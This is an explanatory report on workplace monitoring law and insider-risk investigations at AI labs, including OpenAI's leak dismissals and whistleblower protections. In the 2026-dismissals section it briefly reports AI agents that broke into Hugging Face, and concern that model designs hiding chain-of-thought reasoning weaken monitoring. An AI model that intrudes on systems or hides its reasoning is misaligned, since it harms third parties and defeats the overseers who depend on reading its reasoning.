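Security monitoring can also be more intrusive than warehouse monitoring, because an employee's prompts to an AI assistant can reveal far more about them than scanner data does.

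### The Bărbulescu factors

The European Court of Human Rights set out the main questions in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in charge of sales, had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company recorded his messages for about a week in July 2007 and confronted him with 45 pages of them, including exchanges with his brother and his fiancée about his health and sex life. It then dismissed him for personal use of company equipment, which its rules banned.

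The court found, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence. He knew about the ban, but the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had told him beforehand that it might read his messages. The judgment binds states rather than companies, but French and British courts have to take it into account in dismissal claims.

No court appears to have applied the factors to prompts. For an AI lab in London or Paris, they might work out as follows.

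| Factor | Log of file transfers | Log of prompts to AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Describe the devices and destinations covered | State plainly that security staff may read the text |
| Extent and intrusion | Time, size and destination, without the contents | Full text of what a person asked |
| Employer's reason | Strong, since stolen weights can't be recovered | Strong after an incident, weak for reading everyone's |
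| Milder alternatives | Blocking unapproved destinations | Limiting what the assistant can retrieve |
| Consequences for staff | A delayed transfer, or an inquiry | Possible exposure of private matters |
| Safeguards | Individual logins for analysts | Approval from outside the security team before anyone opens the text |

The transfer log would probably pass, even with a long retention period. Storing prompts is defensible if nobody opens the log until there is an incident. Software that scans every prompt for signs of disloyalty is the hardest to defend, because it examines content from thousands of people whom nobody suspects.

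Employers can sometimes monitor staff during an investigation without telling them. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted ten days of hidden filming at a supermarket where the manager had found large stock losses and suspected staff of theft. The suspicion was reasonable, the losses were serious, and the cameras covered a limited area. A lab that finds a transfer it can't explain could similarly monitor one account briefly without telling its owner.

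### British guidance and German works councils

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), its data protection regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers. The ICO expects employers to tell staff what they monitor and why, to choose the least intrusive method, and to write an impact assessment before any monitoring that poses a high risk to people's rights. It accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional cases, such as suspected crime, and with senior management's approval. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff, because ID cards would have been enough.

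The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes some security monitoring easier to justify. Where an employer needs personal data to detect or prevent crime, it no longer has to weigh that purpose against the employee's interests. It still has to show that it needs the data, so Amazon would still have trouble justifying its data retention. Separate 2018 regulations let British businesses intercept messages on their own systems for purposes such as detecting unauthorised use, if they make reasonable efforts to inform users.

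In France an employer must consult the staff's elected committee before introducing monitoring. Under Germany's stricter Works Constitution Act, a works council elected by employees must approve any technical system capable of monitoring behaviour or performance. This applies whatever the employer's intention, so a tool bought for security also needs approval. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The approval process gives staff a chance to argue about alert rules, access and retention before the software runs, but it can also delay a new control for months. The employer doesn't need this approval where employees haven't elected a council.

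A company recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots on a web developer's work computer, then dismissed him for private use. In 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to accept the recordings as evidence because the company had no concrete suspicion of a serious breach when it installed the software. A lab that monitors too broadly can therefore lose a dismissal case because the court excludes its evidence.

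### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include any meant "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. It has no general exemption for corporate security. Some systems that perform only narrow tasks are exempt from the high-risk class, but not if they profile individuals. Behaviour analytics very likely counts as profiling because it scores individual people. A simple rule that blocks files going to an unapproved address may not count as AI at all.

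Before using a high-risk system, an employer must inform workers and their representatives. It must also assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A lab that builds its own detector, as Google did with Facade, would also take on the developer's duties, including risk management, testing and technical documentation.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for workplace systems. The Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it does not cover software that searches the wording of emails for resentment.

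### Decisions made by software

The GDPR already restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber for breaking this rule. According to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026), Uber's software monitored drivers between 2018 and 2022 and deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings. The regulator found that humans had no meaningful involvement in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made them. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, filed a complaint for more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Décisions automatisées*.

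Uber has appealed. It told Reuters (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. The regulator disputes the second claim. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

Fraud detection is a security purpose, but it did not protect Uber from the regulator. Automatically holding a researcher's file transfer until a colleague approves it is unlikely to count as a decision with serious effects, but automatically locking him out of every system and stopping his pay would. A short lock while an analyst looks at the alert is less clear, and the appeal may clarify how brief a suspension must be to avoid counting. The UK's 2025 Act is looser and allows most such automated decisions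 if the employer tells the person, lets them respond and provides human review on request.

### Federal law and New York

American federal law starts from consent rather than necessity. The Wiretap Act, which Congress extended to electronic messages in 1986, forbids intercepting communications in transit. An employer may do so if one party consents, and a signed monitoring policy usually counts as consent. An employer may also listen through telephone equipment used in the ordinary course of business. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a federal appeals court held that this exception lets an employer monitor business calls but requires it to stop listening once it learns a call is personal. Under another part of the 1986 law, a company that provides its own email or messaging service can generally read messages stored there.

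A US lab whose staff have signed a monitoring policy faces few federal limits on monitoring its own systems. No general federal rule requires it to show that a less intrusive method would not have worked, or to delete the records after 31 days. Labour law restricts spying on union activity, and whistleblower law protects people who report wrongdoing.

New York requires employers who monitor email, telephone or internet use to give new staff written notice, obtain an acknowledgement and post the notice where employees can see it. Penalties start at $500 and rise to $3,000 for a third offence. The law exempts systems that don't target an individual and only manage the volume or type of traffic or protect the network, so it exempts a general spam filter but would not exempt a behaviour score attached to a named researcher.

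### California's privacy rules

California law is closer to Europe's, because the state constitution protects privacy against private employers as well as the government. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), the director of a home for abused children had hidden a camera in an office because someone was using a computer there at night to view pornography. The California Supreme Court found that the camera intruded on the privacy of the two women who worked in the room. They still lost, because the employer had a serious reason for the camera, ran it only after hours and never recorded them. The reasoning is similar to that in *López Ribalda*.

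State law also requires every party's consent to record a confidential conversation, so a lab investigator who secretly recorded an interview with a suspected insider could be committing an offence.

Since 2023 the California Consumer Privacy Act has covered employees of larger companies. These companies must tell staff what data they collect, why, and how long they keep it. Staff can ask for a copy, correct errors and request deletion, with an exception for data the company needs for security. From January 2027, rules under the Act require companies to notify employees before using software that replaces human judgment in decisions such as dismissal or suspension, and usually to let them opt out or appeal to a person. The same rules require a risk assessment of software that infers an employee's behaviour or reliability from systematic observation, as insider detection does.

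Separate civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated employment decisions and require employers to keep the related data for four years. Under these rules, an employee whose foreign phone calls raised his score could ask a court to examine the system's effect on colleagues of the same national origin.

### The laws signed in September 2026

On 30 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed three bills that affect monitoring at work, including the No Robo Bosses Act. The act takes effect on 1 July 2027 and forbids employers to discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on an automated system. It covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026). It exempts firewalls, antivirus software and identity and access management tools. Behaviour analytics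 isn't on that list, so insider-risk scores are probably covered if they help decide who loses a job.

An employer that relies "primarily" on such a score must have a person corroborate it, and can't use it if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must receive written notice with the decision and can ask for a description of the data used. Human review matters because most people flagged by such systems are innocent. But the law lets the reviewer corroborate a score with the same data that produced it, which is a weak second test. The statute doesn't define "primarily", so a company may argue that the score was only a lead.

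The Act is narrower than the version Newsom vetoed in 2025. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) notes that the earlier bill also covered job assignments, evaluations and contractors. Taking a researcher off a sensitive project because of a score may therefore fall outside the new law, unless a court treats it as discipline.

AB 1883, in force from 1 January 2027, bans AI surveillance tools that infer a person's emotional state or collect data from the nervous system. It defines surveillance tools to include anything that gathers information about employees' communications without a human observer, according to National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* (2026). The ban therefore appears to cover software that searches messages for anger or resentment, which a believer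 in the critical path model might want. The EU's narrower ban would allow such software. The exception for workplace safety may not cover theft. Employers can be fined up to $500 per violation, and employees can sue for the fines on the state's behalf.

Lawyers' summaries of AB 1883 differ on what it covers. National Law Review's *California Signs Landmark New AI Workplace Laws on Termination, Layoffs and Surveillance* (2026) includes bans on inferring protected characteristics, on some inferences from a person's gait and on using facial recognition for discipline. Other summaries list only emotions and neural data. The longer list may reflect an earlier draft, so a lab should check the statute before buying tools that do any of these things.

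The third bill, AB 1331, bars surveillance in workplace bathrooms and generally lets staff leave tracking devices outside. Employers can still require a badge to open a locked bathroom if the badge can't record and contains no AI.

### One programme for San Francisco and London

Suppose a lab has 3,000 staff in San Francisco and 1,000 in London. Researchers in both offices use the same repositories, so running a separate system for each office would split the logs and make a theft harder to trace. A single programme built to the British standard would also satisfy most Californian rules. The retention periods below are judgments, since neither British nor Californian law sets a fixed period for these logs.

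| Record | Who may open it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers to outside accounts and devices (time, size, destination) | Security analysts | 24 months |
| Access to model weights and restricted code | Security analysts | 24 months |
| Prompts to internal AI tools, with the answers | Nobody, unless Legal approves a search tied to a specific incident | 90 days |
| Keystrokes, screenshots and webcam images | Not collected | None |

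Keeping records for two years would have preserved all of Ding's uploads until Google searched for them. Ninety days would have been enough for the questions that Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly put to OpenAI's internal tool in August and September 2026, because the company found the microphone on 30 September. The lab could keep a copy for longer if it opened an inquiry.

Every employee should receive the same written notice, covering what the lab records and why, who can read the records, and when the lab deletes them. The notice doesn't have to reveal the size of transfer that triggers an alert. San Francisco staff sign to acknowledge the notice, which counts as consent under the federal Wiretap Act. In London, a signature proves only that the employee read the notice, so the lab completes an impact assessment and relies on its need to prevent theft as the legal basis for monitoring. If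 analysts in San Francisco can open London records, the lab also needs a legal basis for sending personal data to the United States, such as the UK's data bridge for certified companies or a standard contract.

In either office, the lab should not let software dismiss anyone or scan messages for emotions, and managers should not use the security logs for appraisals. Investigators should not record interviews without telling everyone present, or open an employee's private email account, even if it is still logged in on a work laptop. Background checks need their own notices and permissions. The lab can watch one person covertly if it already has evidence of a serious breach, and then only for a fixed period that a senior lawyer has approved in writing.

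Suppose that on the same evening the software holds a large transfer from a researcher in each office. The London transfer turns out to be legitimate, and an analyst releases it. If the London researcher later asks for her data, the lab normally has a month to provide it, including the alert.

The San Francisco researcher had no approval, and older logs show six similar transfers to a private account. Legal approves a search of his prompts from those dates, and an investigator interviews him before the lab decides anything. If the lab dismisses him after July 2027 and relied mainly on a behaviour score, it must tell him in writing that it did and name someone he can contact. It must also keep the data behind that score for four years, instead of the 24 months that apply to everyone else's records.

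## Leak investigations at OpenAI and the effect of monitoring on staff

A leaked file may go to a reporter or regulator rather than a competitor. OpenAI has dismissed at least five researchers over alleged leaks since 2024. It has not publicly accused any of them of helping a competitor or a foreign state, and at least four of them dispute its account.

### The 2024 dismissals

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 after an internal investigation, according to a report by The Information cited in Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Both had worked on the superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. The report did not make clear what they had allegedly leaked. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* noted that OpenAI had been advertising since at least mid-January for an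 insider-risk investigator whose work included "analyzing anomalous activities", but nothing public links that job to the dismissals.

The details come from Aschenbrenner himself, as the blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that a company lawyer had questioned him about his views on security and his loyalty to OpenAI. Investigators then searched his messages and documents and found that he had sent a brainstorming document to three outside researchers for comment. He says he had removed anything sensitive, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he called the document benign.

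Aschenbrenner also said that OpenAI had formally warned him for sending board members his memo about foreign spying and named the memo as a major reason for firing him. Афиша Daily's *NYT узнала о взломе внутренней переписки OpenAI*, relaying the New York Times, reports that he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI denied any link between the dismissal and his security concerns, and disagreed with many of his claims.

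If his account is right, investigators searched one person's whole record instead of tracing one file. A search that broad turns up something against almost anyone. A researcher who breaks a confidentiality rule in one of every 10,000 messages will have broken it about twice after 20,000 messages. Investigators who search only the people they already distrust will find breaches only among those people.

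### The 2026 dismissals

The fullest account of the 2026 case is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It begins with a technical dispute about chains of thought, the readable intermediate steps that reasoning models write out. OpenAI staff used these records to investigate the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worried that new designs would make models harder to understand, and Balesni helped write a proposal that companies agree to avoid designs that hide the steps.

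Balesni discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI also authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt was also helping METR, another safety non-profit, with its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Korbak has said he was OpenAI's technical contact for both groups, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. He messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

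On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. Investigators told Balesni they suspected Greenblatt, who denies it. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had switched on disappearing messages in their chats with him. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October, in simultaneous meetings.

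The two sides disagree about nearly everything that followed.

| Point in dispute | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | Korbak says he heard only that he had used "unsanctioned channels" with a third party | They broke clear policies on sensitive information |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are ordinary good practice | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason |
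| An executive's email | Wang says the company cited her repeated access, which she had asked it to remove almost a year earlier | The access itself was not a problem |
| The Information's story | They deny being the source | It has published no evidence that they were |
| Safety concerns | Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety first | The dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns |

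Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also includes Korbak's version, adding that he understood the complaint to be about his communication with METR, which he said was his job. The denial about The Information comes from the researchers' open letter, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

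In a public statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI claims a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company as finding a "pattern of misconduct". OpenAI has given no details of either. It may have stronger evidence than it has shown, and its policy of keeping employment matters private spares former staff some public accusations. But nobody outside the company can check its claims, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation.

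OpenAI had a safety reason as well as a commercial one to look for the source. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the article "confused" but worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. A leak can encourage rivals to copy a design along with its drawbacks.

No public account mentions an alert from OpenAI's monitoring software. The inquiry began with a news story, and the best-known evidence came from personal phones, which company logs don't normally cover. California law generally forbids employers from asking for employees' personal messages, but allows it when they reasonably believe the messages are relevant to a misconduct investigation. Employees can refuse, but few would expect refusing to help them during a leak inquiry.

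Using disappearing messages is poor evidence that someone leaked. Suppose that 200 employees knew about a secret design, one of them leaked it, and half of the innocent ones used disappearing messages with someone outside. Even if the leaker used them too, he would be one of about 100 people who did. The setting also deletes messages that could clear an innocent person. OpenAI may therefore have been unable to resolve its suspicion, as the CIA was in its old polygraph cases.

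Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, have asked OpenAI what the three shared, with whom, and whether it has fired anyone else for talking to safety groups. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their 29 October letter gave the company until 13 November to answer. It also says two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

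### When the leaker is a whistleblower

In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration was investigating whether five of its scientists had disclosed confidential information about medical devices. The scientists were whistleblowers who had been telling Congress that the agency was approving unsafe devices. Software on their work laptops took screenshots and recorded their typing, producing an archive of about 80,000 pages, according to the New York Times. The archive included messages to congressional staff, lawyers and journalists. In 2012 the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, urged agencies to ensure that monitoring did not deter lawful disclosures.

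The agency did not need a special tool to find those messages. Software that records everything an employee sends will also record a letter to a regulator, and a data-loss prevention rule that blocks unapproved addresses will probably block the regulator's address too.

US law protects whistleblowers depending mainly on what they report and to whom. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, which xAI used against Xuechen Li, gives immunity from liability to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover giving the same document to a journalist or a safety non-profit.

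Contracts can silence people before they disclose anything. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that whistleblower law protects people who report crimes, but many of the risks they feared came from legal activity.

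In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up the rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips. An SEC rule forbids impeding reports to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action.

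California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written partly to address conduct that is legal but dangerous. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Suspected lawbreaking | Government agencies, and managers or colleagues who can investigate |
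| SB 53 | Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can investigate |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses that could let foreign entities obtain AI technology, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to serious dangers | Federal officials, Congress and supervisors |

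Under SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to his dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. This helps because, as Sayidali and colleagues stress, employees can hardly ever prove retaliation.

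None of these laws would protect messages to Greenblatt. SB 53 might protect Balesni's talks with the board member and the executive, if a court accepted that hidden reasoning posed a danger on that scale. Aschenbrenner's memo to the board about Chinese spying fits the federal bill better than it fit any law in force when he lost his job.

The federal bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025. The text of the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists three Democrats and two more Republicans as sponsors. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. Senator Chuck Grassley's office's *Support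 Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announces that 22 groups had endorsed the bill and explains that the committee on health, education, labour and pensions is responsible for it, rather than Grassley's own. Under the bill, employees could complain to the Labor Department and then sue for reinstatement and double back pay. Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that no contract could waive these rights.

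### What monitoring does to behaviour

Monitoring may also change how the other employees behave. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2021), in *Stripped of Agency*, surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those under monitoring were more likely to admit ignoring instructions, damaging property or stealing office equipment. Employers may simply monitor the staff they trust least, so the researchers also gave about 200 other employees tasks with a chance to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Employees in that half cheated more and were more likely to hold the person in charge of the surveillance responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly.

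Participants who cheated in the experiment did not risk their careers, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the amount of theft at a company. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples and also found a link between electronic monitoring and misconduct at work, but a weak one, with a correlation of 0.09. If half of a workforce were monitored and half of all staff broke some rule, a correlation of that size would mean that rule-breaking was 9 percentage points more common among the monitored staff. Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples with 23,461 people and found more stress under monitoring and no gain in performance. Attitudes were better where employers monitored openly and less invasively.

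Some field studies found that monitoring reduces misconduct. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) followed 392 restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiting staff. Theft fell and sales rose, mostly because the existing staff changed their behaviour. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) studied call-centre workers who could claim credit for calls that had not succeeded. When the company appeared to catch fewer false claims, a significant fraction of workers made more of them, but many others did not. How workers responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them.

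These results can be reconciled, because the restaurants and the call centre checked for one kind of dishonesty that staff knew was wrong, whereas much of the pooled research concerns general surveillance of how people work. For an AI lab, this is another reason to prefer a rule against sending files to private accounts over scoring each researcher's behaviour. But none of these studies involved espionage or research staff, and findings about waiters may not apply to people who can build the monitoring software themselves.

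### Grievance as a security risk

In the critical path model, a grievance is a step towards betrayal, and intrusive monitoring can cause one. Nobody has measured how often it does. In a lab of 4,000 staff with four insiders, monitoring that deterred one of them but embittered another employee enough to steal would leave the number of insiders at four. An experiment on a few hundred people could not detect a change from four insiders to five, so a weak average effect on petty misconduct doesn't show whether monitoring raises or lowers the number of insiders.

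Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and Wang expects employees to hide problems from auditors. Both have an interest in making these claims, but people who fear investigators will not volunteer the reports that help catch insiders, and they will move their conversations from Slack to private phones. As more honest employees do this, using private chats becomes even weaker evidence of dishonesty.

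### Checks on the investigators

Investigators can abuse their access like anyone else. Nathan Laatsch, who offered secrets to a foreign government, worked in an insider-threat division. A lab can bar its security team from opening an employee's messages alone, the same rule it applies to model weights. Someone outside the team's chain of command, such as an outside lawyer who answers to a board committee, would approve each search in writing, and the approval would name the suspected breach, the person and the dates. The approver would also check the log of searches that investigators ran. Waiting for approval would delay urgent cases, but the software can hold a suspicious transfer while the approver reads the request.

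A fixed scope matters most when the employee under investigation has criticised the company. If investigators looking for the source of one article find an unrelated complaint about a manager, they should not be able to use the complaint. California already has a similar limit. An employer that obtains personal messages under the misconduct exception may use them only for the misconduct investigation or a related proceeding.

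Reporting channels need protection from the monitoring system. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A form on the company network is not anonymous if the network logs which laptop opened it. An outside firm could host the form so that staff can reach it from their own phones. Alerts about messages to regulators could go to an outside lawyer instead of the security team.

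A thief might try to use that route to send out stolen files by calling them a complaint. The lawyer could still have the company block model weights or thousands of documents, and let a short report through without telling the employee's managers. Someone reporting a danger seldom needs to send that much material.

Outside evaluators need written rules too. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", and says its employees should share information with them except in listed categories, such as model architectures. OpenAI has run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, though METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. Researchers can check a list like Anthropic's to see what they may discuss. If the list also named the approved channels, an investigator could check an accusation against it without inferring guilt from a phone setting.
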